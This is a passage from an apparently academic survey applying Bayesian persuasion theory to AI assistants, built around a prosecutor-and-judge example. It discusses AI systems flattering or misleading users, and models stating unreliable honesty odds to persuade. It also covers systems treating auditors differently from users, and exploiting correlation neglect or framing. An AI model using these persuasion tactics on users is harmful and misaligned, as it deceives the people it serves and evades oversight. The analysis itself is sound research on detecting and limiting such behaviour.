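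### What limits on personal data would do

Akbulut and colleagues describe several sources of personal data that assistants can now use, including memory of earlier conversations, data from other companies' apps, and settings in which users describe themselves, such as Gemini's "personal context" and ChatGPT's "custom instructions". In their own trial, they gave the model memory by adding a summary of past sessions to its instructions, which they updated each night.

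If advertising funded an assistant, the sender would have an interest in what users buy, and the summary of each user that makes the assistant's answers more relevant could also show which pitch would work. The five-judge example applies most directly to this case. If the law barred the prosecutor from using data about individual judges, his conviction rate would fall from 0.562 to 0.396, and the judges' average gain would rise from 0 to 0.126. Wrongful convictions would fall from 28 to about 13 per 100 trials. The two most sceptical judges would gain nothing, because the prosecutor's best single scheme leaves one of them indifferent and doesn't persuade the other.

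Partial limits would achieve much less. If the prosecutor could keep one yes-or-no answer about each judge, he would get 0.481, and with two he would get almost everything. Cutting a user's file from a hundred facts to ten might therefore change very little if the ten include the ones that matter. Limiting storage would do little against a system that can relearn the same facts within a few messages. Blurring the data could work better where it makes the data too unreliable to act on, like a tip that is right less than 76% of the time.

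The benefit of limiting a sender's data also depends on what the sender is rewarded for. A prosecutor rewarded for correct verdicts would reveal everything to all five judges, so he would gain nothing from knowing which one he faced. Limits on data about the judges' beliefs would then make no difference, but limits on other data could do harm. For example, an assistant with no record of a user's allergy may recommend the wrong medicine.

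A similar problem arises in Acemoglu and colleagues' model. If the platform couldn't learn which products are glossy, it couldn't exploit lasting gloss, but it also couldn't help users avoid products whose gloss soon fades. Acemoglu and colleagues consider limiting price discrimination and limiting the size of platforms, though they think size limits may be too blunt. They also consider telling users about the manipulation, but this may not change what users do. If users understood what the platform knows, they could treat an offer of any product other than the one they rate highest as a sign of manipulation, and the platform could no longer profit from its data.

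In this model, letting people delete their own data would protect them less than it seems to. The platform learns what is glossy from other users with similar characteristics, so it can still manipulate someone who erases her history as long as it can tell which group she belongs to.

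## Can a deployed AI system commit to how it informs people?

If a prosecutor commits to how he will inform a judge, she is no worse off than she would be without him, even if he knows everything about her. Commitment requires that the sender keep to its scheme after seeing the state and that the receiver know what the scheme is. The prosecutor meets both conditions because the law makes him report every result and the judge can see which tests he ordered. An AI system may meet only one of these conditions. For example, a model with frozen weights can't change its policy mid-conversation, but its users don't know what that policy is.

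### When the judge is wrong about the scheme

The table shows what happens in the judge example when either part fails.

| Situation | Convictions | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| The prosecutor keeps to $q=3/7$ and the judge knows it | 60% | 70% |
| The judge knows that he can say anything | 0% | 70% |
| She trusts the 3/7 scheme, but he has moved to $q=0.6$ | 72% | 58% |
| She trusts the 3/7 scheme, but he always says "convict" | 100% | 30% |

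In the second row, the prosecutor is free to say anything. The judge expects him to say "convict" every time, so she ignores him and acquits everyone. Economists call communication *cheap talk* when the sender makes no commitment and the receiver can't check what it says. The judge loses nothing, because the 3/7 scheme didn't help her. If he had been using the cautious scheme with $q=0.2$, she would lose the 16 extra correct verdicts per 100 trials that it gave her. So when commitment fails, the sender persuades a wary receiver less and deceives a trusting one.

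Online learning makes it harder for the receiver to know the scheme. The prosecutor's binary search for the judge's prior works only if she knows each new value of $q$ he tries. Suppose she heard about the $q=0.2$ scheme once and assumes that he still uses it. When he tests $q=0.5$, she convicts, and he concludes that her prior odds are at least 0.5. He tests 0.75 and she convicts again. After ten verdicts he is using a $q$ above 0.999, and she is right in only about 30% of trials. He has greatly overestimated her prior, but his conviction rate has risen at every step, so he has no reason to suspect a mistake.

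A company that retrains a chatbot on users' reactions resembles this prosecutor more than the one in the theory, because its training method scores individual replies, while the theory compares whole schemes that the receiver knows about. If the defendant is innocent and the judge trusts the message, "convict" leads to a conviction and "acquit" doesn't, so each update raises $q$ as long as her trust stays the same. The increases stop only when she becomes suspicious, and then she also ignores "convict" when the defendant is guilty.

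### Counting the messages

A judge who can't see the prosecutor's scheme can still count how often she hears "convict". If the prosecutor raises the probability of saying "convict" when the defendant is innocent from 3/7 to 0.6, the share of trials in which she hears it rises from 60% to 72%. After about 67 trials, this difference is twice the standard error. *Credible Persuasion* (Lin and Liu, 2022) studies a sender whose audience can observe only how often each message is sent. Universities, for example, often publish their grade distributions but not how they grade each student. The sender can depart from its announced scheme undetected as long as it sends each message as often as before. The paper calls a scheme *credible* if no such departure would benefit the sender, given how the receiver reacts to each message.

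Any departure of this kind has to swap cases between messages. With a good and a bad state, an informative scheme is credible only if the sender doesn't gain by persuading the receiver in a bad case instead of a good one:

$$u_S(\text{good},\text{yes})+u_S(\text{bad},\text{no})\;\ge\;u_S(\text{bad},\text{yes})+u_S(\text{good},\text{no}).$$

Here $u_S$ is the sender's payoff, and "yes" is the action it wants. With more states, the sender could also rotate cases among several messages. Lin and Liu prove that a scheme is credible exactly when no such rotation raises the sender's payoff.

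Two of their examples have the same numbers as the courtroom example. In one, a dealer sells used cars, 30% of which are good, and a buyer wants a car only if it is at least as likely to be good as bad. In the other, a school wants employers to hire its students, 30% of whom are able. If the dealer or the school can commit to a scheme, the best one is to pass every good case and 3/7 of the bad ones.

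| Sender | Gain from a "yes" in a good case | Gain from a "yes" in a bad case | Effect of swapping a good case for a bad one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car dealer, who values an unsold good car | 1 | 2 | Dealer gains |
| School, which prefers to place able students | 2 | 1 | School loses |
| Prosecutor | 1 | 1 | None |

The dealer can fail all the good cars and pass the same number of bad ones. If buyers trusted him, he would still sell 60% of his stock but keep the good cars. Buyers who understand this don't believe him, so he sells nothing. The school would only hurt itself by swapping grades in this way, so employers can believe the grades it gives.

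The prosecutor's scheme also passes Lin and Liu's test, but only because his payoff depends solely on the verdict. As long as the frequency of each message stays the same, he has no reason to cheat or to be careful. He could say "acquit" for every guilty defendant and "convict" for six in seven of the innocent ones. The judge would still hear "convict" 60% of the time, and he would get the same number of convictions, but she would be right in only 10% of trials. If he skipped the investigation and said "convict" at random in 60% of cases, she would be right 46% of the time.

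For an AI system, someone would have to publish the totals, because each user sees only her own conversations. Whether the totals would reassure her depends on how the company makes money. Li and Lin's platform, for example, charges by the token. If hopeless requests use more tokens because users keep trying, the platform is in the car dealer's position, and users have no reason to believe its encouragement. If it earns more from satisfied users who return, it is in the school's position.

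Counting also works only if the scheme stays fixed long enough. The prosecutor's binary search changes $q$ after about two trials on average, but the judge needs 67 trials. Even an honest system's totals would shift whenever people started asking harder questions.

### Reputation

If the truth comes out after each trial, later judges can punish a prosecutor who lied. In Best and Quigley's *Persuasion for the Long Run* (2017), a long-lived sender faces a sequence of receivers who each play once, and its only reason to be honest is that later receivers may stop believing it. Best and Quigley show that a patient sender can do as well on average as one with full commitment only if receivers can observe past accuracy perfectly and the best scheme is *partitional*, meaning that each state always produces the same message. The 3/7 scheme isn't partitional, because an innocent defendant can produce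 either message.

The courtroom numbers show why randomising is a problem. Let $V$ be the highest average conviction rate the prosecutor can sustain, and let $\delta$ be the value he puts on a conviction in the next trial, relative to one now. He will say "acquit" for an innocent defendant only if saying "convict" wouldn't pay him more. His payoff in that case is therefore what "acquit" earns him: nothing now and at most $V$ later. With a guilty defendant he gets at most one conviction now and $V$ later. So

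$$V\;\le\;0.3\,\big[(1-\delta)+\delta V\big]+0.7\,\delta V,$$

which simplifies to $V\le 0.3$. He can reach 30% by always telling the truth. If judges would ignore him forever after one lie, honesty pays as long as $\delta$ is at least $1/1.3$, or about 0.77. So when every lie comes to light and he has no other way to commit, he can do no better than full disclosure, and the judge is always right.

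A less detailed record can restore the prosecutor's advantage. The published version, *Persuasion for the long run*, finds that if the record contains only coarse summary statistics, as is common online, the sender can sustain even the Bayesian persuasion outcome with no extra loss. For example, a website might report only whether the prosecutor kept within 30 false "convict" messages per 100 trials, so no single false message would bring a punishment. If he gets the outcome he likes best, the judge's accuracy falls from 100% to 70%. A user may therefore learn less from an assistant's overall accuracy score than from a public list of its errors, even if the score is correct.

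Mathevet, Pearce and Stacchetti (2022), in *Reputation for a Degree of Honesty*, reach a different result by assuming that receivers think the sender may be a mechanical type that always follows one fixed scheme. A strategic sender can then build a reputation by imitating that type. The state and the message become public after every round. If the sender is patient enough and the mechanical type's $q$ is just below 3/7, the sender's average payoff comes close to the full-commitment conviction rate of 60%.

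This kind of reputation doesn't protect every receiver. Suppose the judge is 90% sure that the prosecutor is a mechanical type with $q=0.2$. Even if she expects a strategic prosecutor to say "convict" every time, the chance that an innocent defendant produces "convict" is only $0.9\times0.2+0.1=0.28$, well below 3/7, so she follows the message. If he then lies and the truth comes out, her belief that he is mechanical falls to 64%, and he has to be more careful. In the equilibrium that Mathevet and colleagues study, a sender with a very high reputation also lies with certainty, and the receiver still believes the message.

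They also find that a sender with a given level of patience does badly if it imitates a mechanical type too close to the full-commitment scheme, unless its reputation is already extremely high. *Marginal Reputation* (2024) gives more general conditions under which a reputation secures the commitment payoff. These conditions cover some persuasion problems if the sender slightly prefers not to lie. With such a preference, the prosecutor in Lin and Liu's test would also no longer be indifferent.

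Reputation should work best on AI systems whose mistakes users soon discover, such as coding assistants. People who take an assistant's advice on jobs or relationships may never find out what would have happened if they had ignored it, and other users don't see the conversation. An update can also make a good record out of date, because the record describes the old version.

The reputation at stake is usually the company's. OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update within days, so companies do respond to some visible failures. But if a company trains a model to maximise the immediate reaction to each reply, $\delta$ is zero in training. The company then has to penalise long-term loss of trust in the training objective, or refuse to release versions that would cause it.

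### Partial commitment and how people use it

Commitment can also be a matter of degree. In the models of Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2021) and Min (2021), as Lin and Liu explain, the sender can alter the message from its announced scheme with some fixed probability. Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2022), in *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, built an experiment on a similar model. The message comes from the announced scheme with probability $\rho$, and otherwise from a scheme the sender chose in secret after seeing the state.

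In the courtroom, the prosecutor says "convict" whenever he is free to choose. If he announces a scheme with probability $a$ of "convict" for an innocent defendant, the true probability is

$$q=\rho a+(1-\rho).$$

With $\rho=0.8$, he announces $a=2/7$, a more honest scheme than he would otherwise need. This brings $q$ to 3/7, and he still gets convictions in 60% of trials. But if $\rho$ is below 4/7, even a perfectly honest announcement leaves $q$ too high, so the judge ignores him and he gets no convictions.

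She can also overestimate $\rho$. If she thinks it is 0.8 when it is really 0.6, the prosecutor's announcement of 2/7 wins him convictions in 70% of trials, and she decides only 60% of trials correctly. Similarly, if a company describes one version of its model but tests another in 40% of conversations, users who have read the description could trust the replies too much.

In Fréchette and colleagues' experiment, 384 students at New York University played 25 paid rounds, changing partners each time. The computer drew a ball from an urn with one red and two blue balls. The receiver earned $2 for guessing the colour correctly, and the sender earned $2 if the receiver guessed red. This is the judge example with a prior of one third. Senders could misreport the colour in half of the groups, and could conceal but not misreport it in the rest. The commitment level was 20%, 80% or 100%.

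The table shows how much information the senders passed on in the last ten rounds, measured as the correlation between the ball's colour and the guess a perfect Bayesian would make from the messages. The correlation is 0 if the messages reveal nothing useful and 1 if they reveal everything.

| What the sender could do | | 20% commitment | 80% commitment | 100% commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misreport | Predicted | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
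| | Observed | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| Conceal, but not misreport | Predicted | 1 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| | Observed | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.77 |

People used commitment as the theory predicts, but less effectively. When senders had 80% commitment and could misreport, the schemes they announced were fairly informative (0.43), but the ones they chose after seeing the ball conveyed almost no information (0.02). Receivers adjusted for the level of commitment, mostly disregarding the announced scheme when commitment was 20% and responding to it when commitment was complete.

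About 46% of the strategies in the group with 80% commitment were close to the theory's prediction. In another 30%, the sender said "red" whatever the colour, both in the announced scheme and after seeing the ball. Fréchette and colleagues call this *commitment blindness*, because these senders behaved as if they couldn't commit. Always saying "red" made their messages useless and cost them money. The experiment can't show whether they misunderstood commitment, misjudged the receivers or found the task too complicated.

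Preventing false statements made more difference than increasing commitment. The theory predicts 1 for senders with little commitment who couldn't misreport, because a prosecutor who can withhold evidence but can't fake it will show proof of guilt whenever he has it. The judge can then treat silence as a sign of innocence and be right every time. More commitment makes things worse for her, because it lets him promise to stay silent about some guilty defendants too, so silence no longer implies innocence.

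With full commitment, the two kinds of rule should produce equally informative messages, but measured informativeness was 0.77 under one and 0.34 under the other. Fréchette and colleagues see this as a new reason to make misreporting harder. For an AI assistant, it is a reason to give users evidence they can check, such as a test to run or a document to open. Users would still have to notice when something is missing, and they may misread messages even when they know the scheme.

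### AI systems that describe their own scheme

Condorelli and Furlan's *Cheap Talking Algorithms* and *The Algorithmic Advantage* (2026) belong to a literature on communication by learning algorithms. In cheap talk, an algorithm that sends messages doesn't announce a scheme, so its messages can acquire a reliable meaning only from how it has used them. A judge receiving these messages would have to learn from results. If the prosecutor uses $q=0.6$, "convict" is right about 42% of the time. She would need to learn the truth in about 140 cases where the message was "convict" for the gap between 42% and 50% to reach twice the standard error. A sender that changed its scheme more often than that could keep her from detecting the gap.

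In *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025), language models announce a scheme inside the conversation by stating how likely they are to be honest. The method picks these odds to be as persuasive as possible. In one example, a car seller tells the buyer to assume that, if the car is bad, there is an 80% chance he is lying and a 20% chance he is being honest. The buyer can use these odds to update her belief by Bayes' rule. One version of the method spells out the calculation, and another expresses the same reasoning in everyday language.

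In the largest test, DeepSeek-V3.1 tried to persuade other language models in 1,000 scenarios. These models knew about Bayesian persuasion and what was at stake for them. The version with calculations succeeded in 98% of cases, compared with 38% for a baseline that used emotional appeals and other rhetoric. When both sides had to work out the stakes for themselves, the everyday version succeeded in 98% of cases and the rhetorical baseline in 74%. Small models were easy to persuade with any method, so high success rates against them are weak evidence for any method.

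He and colleagues also tested whether the calculations had to be correct, with DeepSeek-V3.2 on both sides.

| Calculations in the message | Success if the listener knew about Bayesian persuasion | Success if it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80% | 55% |
| Wrong | 56% | 26% |
| Irrelevant to the decision | 75% | 47% |

The listeners penalised wrong calculations, but irrelevant ones worked nearly as well as correct ones. He and colleagues conclude that the appearance of authority probably explains more of the effect than correct Bayesian reasoning does, though they caution that their test doesn't cleanly separate the two. In a separate comparison, 25 AI researchers preferred the Bayesian messages to the baselines 63% of the time. Some said the calculations gave "a sense of authority" even when they hadn't fully checked them.

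With this method, the model describes a scheme but isn't committed to following it. The model sees the true state before it writes any of the message, including what it says about its own honesty. A prosecutor could describe the 3/7 scheme to the judge and then say "convict" every time. He et al. warn that widespread use of such strategies could make people sceptical of what models say about themselves, and their experiments don't cover trust over longer periods. A stated scheme would be more credible if someone other than the model had checked it.

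### Weights, specifications and audits

Collina and colleagues define commitment as fixing a model's weights, which stops the system from adopting a new policy after it reads a user's question. But the commitment lasts only until the next update, which may come within hours. Even with fixed weights, a company can change the instructions that go with each conversation or the memories the model draws on. Most users also wouldn't learn from published weights how often the model encourages a bad plan.

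A company can instead publish a specification of how its model should behave. Users then know what the company intends, but they face whatever scheme training produced. The specification may also be too vague to help. The judge needs to know whether $q$ is above or below 3/7, though not its exact value. A user who reads "The assistant should avoid flattery" still can't tell whether praise for her business plan is strong enough evidence to act on. The company could make the specification more useful by promising a limit that others can test, such as a maximum approval rate for plans with a known serious flaw.

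An outside auditor could measure that rate by giving the prosecutor cases in which the defendant is known to be innocent. If his true $q$ is 0.35, the auditor would need about 150 such cases before the gap between 0.35 and 3/7 reached twice the standard error. An AI system can complete 150 test conversations quickly, so the audit could remain practical even if the system is updated often. Finding realistic cases with known answers is harder, and so is making sure that the system treats the auditor as it treats everyone else.

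Personalisation makes that last problem worse. A prosecutor who could identify each of the five judges would use $q=1/9$ with the most sceptical and $q=1$ with the most credulous. An auditor who resembled the sceptical judge would find the prosecutor fairly honest. Auditors would need test accounts with different beliefs and histories to detect the difference, and users would need the results for people like themselves.

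Private training objectives also make it hard for users to judge how far to trust an assistant. Fréchette and colleagues note that $\rho$ can also stand for the probability that the sender wouldn't revise its scheme even if it could. A judge who can't see the prosecutor's scheme should then follow his recommendation if she thinks the probability that he tells the truth is at least 4/7, even if he would otherwise always say "convict". A user who doesn't know whether a company rewards its assistant for good advice or for pleasing replies has little basis for such an estimate. An auditor with access to the training objective could help users make one and warn them which way the next update is likely to push the model.

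## What changes when people do not reason as the models assume?

When a company hides what its assistant is rewarded for, users can draw wrong conclusions while reasoning well. People also make mistakes of their own, and the judge in the standard example makes none:

- Her prior is correct.
- She updates it by Bayes' rule.
- She takes the action that is best given her new belief.
- If two actions are equally good, she takes the one the sender prefers.

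Each assumption can fail separately. Some failures help the sender a great deal, and others leave the judge more accurate than perfect reasoning would.

### A mistaken prior

Suppose 30% of defendants are guilty but the judge believes that 45% are. Without messages she still acquits everyone and is right 70% of the time. With messages, she follows "convict" as long as the prosecutor sends it for no more than $0.45/0.55=9/11$ of the innocent defendants. If he uses exactly that value, the results are

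$$\text{convictions}=0.3+0.7\times\tfrac{9}{11}\approx 0.87,\qquad \text{correct verdicts}=0.3+0.7\times\tfrac{2}{11}\approx 0.43.$$

With the messages, she reaches 27 fewer correct verdicts in every 100, and she can't tell. She thinks the message "convict" means a 50% chance of guilt, but the true figure is 34%. She estimates that she is right in 55% of trials with or without the messages, so she regards them as harmless. The guarantee that information never leaves her worse off now holds only for her own estimate of how well she does.

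This means a sender who learns what a receiver will accept can find and exploit her error without knowing that it is an error. The prosecutor's search for the highest $q$ the judge accepts now ends at 9/11 because her prior is wrong. With the right prior, it would have ended at 3/7.

Li and Lin treat the receiver's prior as the settled result of her own faulty learning, so in their model she never corrects it. A judge who later found out who was guilty could correct hers. After about 37 "convict" messages, the gap between 34% and 50% would reach twice the standard error. A user who asks an assistant whether to leave her husband doesn't make that decision often enough to learn from the outcomes in this way.

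### Updating too little or too much

Economists have a standard model of people who react too weakly to evidence. If $\mu_0$ is the prior and $\mu_s$ the correct posterior after message $s$, such a person ends up with the belief

$$\nu_s=w\mu_0+(1-w)\mu_s,$$

where $w$ is the weight that she leaves on her old belief. With $w=0$ she is a perfect Bayesian, and with $w=1$ nothing moves her.

*Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (de Clippel and Zhang, 2022) shows how to handle a large class of rules that includes this one. Under each rule, the receiver's belief is a fixed distortion of the correct posterior, whatever scheme produced that posterior. The sender still chooses a set of correct posteriors that average to the prior, but it scores each one by what the receiver does at the distorted belief. The class also includes mistaken priors and base-rate neglect, in which people give too little weight to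 how common something was to begin with.

The distortion determines how strong the evidence must be before the judge convicts. In every row of the table, 30% of defendants are guilty, and the prosecutor knows how the judge updates her beliefs and uses his best scheme.

| How the judge updates | Correct posterior at which she convicts | Convictions | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| By Bayes' rule | 0.50 | 60% | 70% |
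| Leaves 20% of the weight on her prior | 0.55 | 55% | 75% |
| Leaves 50% of the weight on her prior | 0.70 | 43% | 87% |
| Leaves 80% of the weight on her prior | None | 0% | 70% |
| Partly neglects the base rate (uses the square root of her prior odds) | 0.40 | 76% | 54% |
| Ignores the base rate | 0.30 | 100% | 30% |

The stubborn judges do well because the prosecutor has to offer them better evidence. At $w=5/7$ he has to reveal everything, and above that even proof of guilt won't persuade a judge to convict. But a judge benefits from her stubbornness only if the prosecutor knows about it. If he keeps to the 3/7 scheme, a "convict" signal raises the belief in guilt of a judge with $w=0.5$ to only 0.4, so she acquits everyone and gains nothing.

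De Clippel and Zhang's 2020 draft has a similar result about a shopper who is biased against a product. When the firm chooses what information she gets, a rational shopper buys too often, but a moderately biased one leads the firm to recommend the product only when it is the better choice for her. By contrast, the judge who ignores the base rate convicts everyone, even though the prosecutor's message is always "convict" and so carries no information.

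Senders do not always prefer receivers who react strongly. The prosecutor, who wants a conviction in every state, always prefers a less stubborn judge. But De Clippel and Zhang prove that if two updating rules distort beliefs in different but reversible ways, neither is better for the sender in every persuasion problem. This also holds when one of the rules is Bayes' rule.

In their example, an employee named Abe gathers information for his manager about a new venture, which is equally likely to be good or bad. Abe gains 1 if he runs a good venture, loses 2 if he runs a bad one, and gets nothing if he doesn't run it. The manager gives the venture to Abe when she is fairly confident in it, but to his colleague Bob if her belief that it is good goes above 0.8. Abe therefore can't raise a rational manager's belief above 0.8, so he sometimes encourages a bad venture, and his expected payoff is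 0.25. If the manager instead leaves a tenth of the weight on her prior when she updates, Abe can raise the belief that the evidence justifies to 0.83 without losing the venture to Bob, and his expected payoff rises to 0.30.

*Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) concludes that no single model of human error yields the best strategy in every persuasion problem. A company that practises on a simulated user therefore needs the simulation to make the same mistakes as the real user.

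### One finding told several times

So far the receiver has drawn one conclusion from one message. A chat assistant can present the same evidence in several ways, and people may count it more than once. Economists call this correlation neglect. De Clippel and Zhang note that if someone hears $K$ copies of one message and treats them as independent, she effectively raises the strength of the evidence to the power $K$. The judge's odds of guilt after "convict" become

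$$\frac{0.3}{0.7}\times\frac{1}{q^K},$$

so the prosecutor can raise $q$ to $(3/7)^{1/K}$.

| Copies of each report | Convictions | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 70% |
| 2 | 76% | 54% |
| 5 | 89% | 41% |
| 10 | 94% | 36% |

De Clippel and Zhang cite a proof by Levy, de Barreda and Razin that a sender can get close to the best outcome it could imagine when the receiver treats correlated messages as independent evidence. In a conversation with an AI system, this looks like the most dangerous of the mistakes considered here, because the system can easily paraphrase a finding ten times and each version can sound like a new reason.

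Spreading evidence over time can also help a sender persuade a stubborn receiver. A prosecutor gains nothing from splitting his case in two if the judge is Bayesian and remembers both hearings. Azrieli and Das (2025), in *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, find that the sender gains in many standard settings if the receiver updates too slowly. Suppose the judge with $w=0.5$ updates after each message, starting from the belief she held after the previous one. She sees proof that a defendant is innocent, but her belief in guilt falls only to 0.15. If a second "convict" message would go to every guilty defendant and 3% of innocent ones, receiving it raises her belief to 0.5, and she convicts him despite the earlier proof of his innocence.

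The number of messages can matter even within a single round. In the standard model, the sender loses nothing by replacing all messages that lead to the same action with one recommendation, a result called the revelation principle. De Clippel and Zhang show that it can fail with three or more states. Suppose a defendant is equally likely to have acted alone, to have had an accomplice, or to be innocent. A lone culprit produces a fingerprint match 60% of the time, a culprit with an accomplice produces a witness 60% of the time, and an innocent defendant produces each report half of the time. A judge who overreacts by squaring these probabilities convicts after either report, because 0.36 for guilt is more than 0.25 for innocence. If the prosecutor merges both reports into "convict", the judge compares $0.36+0.36$ with 1 and acquits. A sender that considers only schemes with one message per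 action, as many algorithms do, could miss its best scheme with such a judge.

### Choices that are only nearly right

A receiver can also hold the right belief but choose an action that isn't the best one. Chen and Lin (2023), in *Persuading a Behavioral Agent*, let her take any action whose expected payoff is within $\gamma$ of the best one. The judge's expected payoff is $2\mu-1$ higher from convicting than from acquitting, where $\mu$ is her belief in guilt. With $\gamma=0.1$, she may convict or acquit when $\mu$ is between 0.45 and 0.55.

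If she always resolves this doubt against the prosecutor, he has to raise her belief just above 0.55 and wins convictions in nearly 55% of trials. If she always resolves it in his favour, he only has to raise her belief to 0.45 and wins 67%. The standard 60% lies between these figures, and Chen and Lin prove that this ordering holds more generally. As $\gamma$ shrinks, both of the prosecutor's payoffs approach the standard one, provided that each of the receiver's actions is the only best one in some state. The judge meets this condition because conviction is the only best action when the defendant is guilty, and acquittal is the only best action when the defendant is innocent.

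Without that condition, a tiny imperfection in the receiver's behavior can reduce the sender's payoff to zero. In one of Chen and Lin's examples, the receiver gets nothing from the action the sender wants, whatever the state. The standard model assumes she takes that action when she is indifferent, which gives the sender a payoff of 1/2. If she does not, the sender gets zero under any scheme.

Their framework also covers people whose posteriors are slightly off. If the receiver's belief is off by at most $\varepsilon$ in total variation distance, her expected payoff falls by at most $2\varepsilon$. Small mistakes therefore have small effects here and don't overturn the standard results. The large effects in the earlier tables come from large, consistent mistakes.

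A learning receiver is a partial exception. For example, a judge might ignore the prosecutor's strategy and follow his "convict" message as long as it has been right at least half the time. The prosecutor tells the truth for 100 trials and gets 30 convictions, all correct. Then he says "convict" every time. After another 75 trials, the message's accuracy has fallen to 50%, and the judge stops following it. By then he has won 105 convictions in 175 trials, or 60%, and she has been right 70% of the time, both as in the standard model. Chen and Lin show that the sender can always do almost this well when the receiver uses a common kind of learning algorithm, and they construct another case in which the sender does much better. They leave open what would rule such cases out.

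Feng, Ho and Tang (2022), in *Rationality-Robust Information Design*, use a more specific model of error, known as quantal response. The receiver makes random mistakes, but costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. In the judge's case,

$$\Pr(\text{convict})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(2\mu-1)}}.$$

With $\beta=0$, she is equally likely to convict or acquit whatever her belief, and as $\beta$ grows she comes closer to always making the best choice. With $\beta=10$, she convicts half the time at a belief of 0.5 and 88% of the time at 0.6.

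The 3/7 scheme now wins the prosecutor only 30% of trials, because it leaves the judge at the point where she wavers. His best scheme raises her belief to about 0.62, wins 44% of trials, and makes her right 81% of the time, compared with 69% if he sends nothing. Feng and colleagues show more generally that when the sender, like the prosecutor, doesn't care about the state itself, the best scheme reveals less the more rational the receiver is.

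They also ask what such a sender should do if it doesn't know how error-prone the receiver is. When there are many states, it can use the scheme that would be best for a perfectly rational receiver, as long as it reveals each bad state separately instead of combining them into one discouraging message. It then gets at least half of what it could get if it knew her error rate. Revealing bad states separately helps because she sometimes takes the action the sender wants by mistake, and separating the states adds many more of these mistakes when the news is mildly bad than it removes when the news is severe.

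If the sender's payoff also depends on the state, no scheme guarantees any fixed fraction. This could apply to a platform that earns more when a request fails slowly than when it succeeds immediately. Such a sender has a stronger reason to learn how its users make mistakes.

### Measuring how people update

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Detection via Signaling*, designed a method that finds this out from people's actions. In their first example, a bag holds a fair coin and one that lands heads 90% of the time. You draw a coin, flip it, and see heads. For one dollar you can flip it again and win $1.40 if it lands heads. A Bayesian now thinks the chance of heads is 76% and takes the bet. If someone declines, her belief must still be close to her prior, and in their model, the formula with $w$ above, her $w$ is at least 0.75.

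For the judge, the tester picks a threshold $\tau$ and designs a message that would leave her exactly indifferent if her bias were $\tau$. To do this, the message has to produce a correct posterior of

$$\mu_s=\frac{0.5-0.3\tau}{1-\tau}.$$

With $\tau=0.5$ this is 0.7. If she convicts, her $w$ is at most 0.5, and if she acquits, it is at least 0.5. The informative message comes up in 43% of trials, so the answer takes 2.3 trials on average. Binary search over $\tau$ then estimates $w$ to a precision of $\epsilon$, using a number of tests that grows like $\log(1/\epsilon)$. Chen and colleagues prove that for any single threshold the tester gains nothing by changing schemes along the way, and they give an efficient algorithm for more states and actions.

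Not every degree of bias is testable. No message can separate a judge with $w=0.8$ from one with $w=0.9$, because neither ever convicts.

Chen and colleagues intend their method for good purposes, such as finding out how much biased updating contributes to polarisation. A prosecutor could use it too, but in a case this simple his binary search over $q$ already does the same job, since it finds the weakest evidence the judge will act on, whatever the reason. A stubborn judge with a prior of 0.3 and $w=0.5$ gives exactly the same verdicts as a perfect Bayesian with a prior of 0.155, and the prosecutor can persuade either without knowing which she is. Chen and colleagues can tell the two apart only because they assume the tester knows the judge's prior.

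Chen and colleagues cite experiments by Tang and Ho in which people updated their beliefs in a way close to the linear formula. Researchers disagree about who is most biased. One line of work found that more sophisticated partisans are more biased when they update, but Tappin and colleagues compared people's updates with a correct Bayesian posterior and found that analytical thinkers were less biased.

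### Wording that carries no information

A sender can also change the prior itself. In experiments that Dütting and colleagues cite, people played the same game differently depending on whether it was called the "Community Game" or the "Stock Market Game". The name gave no information about the rules, but it apparently changed what people expected of the other players.

Dütting and colleagues build such effects into the persuasion model. The sender chooses a *framing*, such as a slogan, a tone or a style of argument, before it sees the state. The framing is the same in every state, so it carries no information about the state, but it still gives the receiver a new prior, through a process that the sender can't control and that needn't be Bayesian. When the message arrives, she updates that prior by Bayes' rule.

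In the paper's version of the courtroom example, a small shift in the judge's prior can change her verdicts. Suppose 33% of defendants are guilty, and the prosecutor always sends "convict" for the guilty and for half of the innocent. After hearing "convict", the judge puts the probability of guilt at 0.496, just below the 0.5 she needs to convict, so she acquits everyone. If the prosecutor's choice of words nudges her prior from 0.33 to 1/3, the same message raises her belief to 0.5, and she convicts in about 66% of trials. (The paper swaps the two states when it describes the scheme, but its numbers fit the version given here.)

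This sensitivity is typical. If some message can occur in every state, then for almost all payoffs the sender's result jumps at certain priors. A sender who controls only the framing therefore has to predict its effect precisely, because a small error can sharply change the result. Even with perfect predictions, finding a nearly best framing for a fixed scheme is NP-hard. One prior has to work for all the messages, and a shift that improves the receiver's response to one message can worsen her response to another.

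The problem becomes much easier if the sender chooses the framing and the scheme together. For a judge who starts each trial with a framed prior of $p$ below 0.5, when 30% of defendants are really guilty, the best conviction rate is

$$0.3+0.7\,\frac{p}{1-p},$$

which has no jumps. Near $p=0.3$, a one-point shift in her prior is worth about 1.4 convictions per 100 trials. Dütting and colleagues prove that the sender's best payoff is continuous in general, so a small error in predicting the framing's effect causes only a small loss, as long as the scheme includes a safety margin. If framing could produce any prior at all, and the sender cares only about the action, an efficient algorithm finds the exact optimum. For the prosecutor that optimum is simple: frame the judge's prior up to 0.5 and say "convict" every time.

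Framing makes the mistaken prior more worrying. A sender that can only learn about people has to find a judge who already overestimates guilt, but one that can frame the case may be able to raise a judge's prior from the correct 0.3 to 0.45 and reduce her share of correct verdicts to 43%. Full disclosure would protect her. If "convict" always means guilty and "acquit" always means innocent, her prior no longer matters, however the sender words the case.

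How far language models can do this to people is much less clear. Dütting and colleagues invented a clothing brand, Himalaya, which sells to outdoor enthusiasts and wants to attract fashion-conscious buyers. One language model wrote slogans and product descriptions, another estimated what the target customers would come to believe, and a solver computed the best discounts to go with them. A model also scored each text for accuracy. Over repeated rounds, the combined scores rose above that of the starting text, which the clothing company Patagonia uses.

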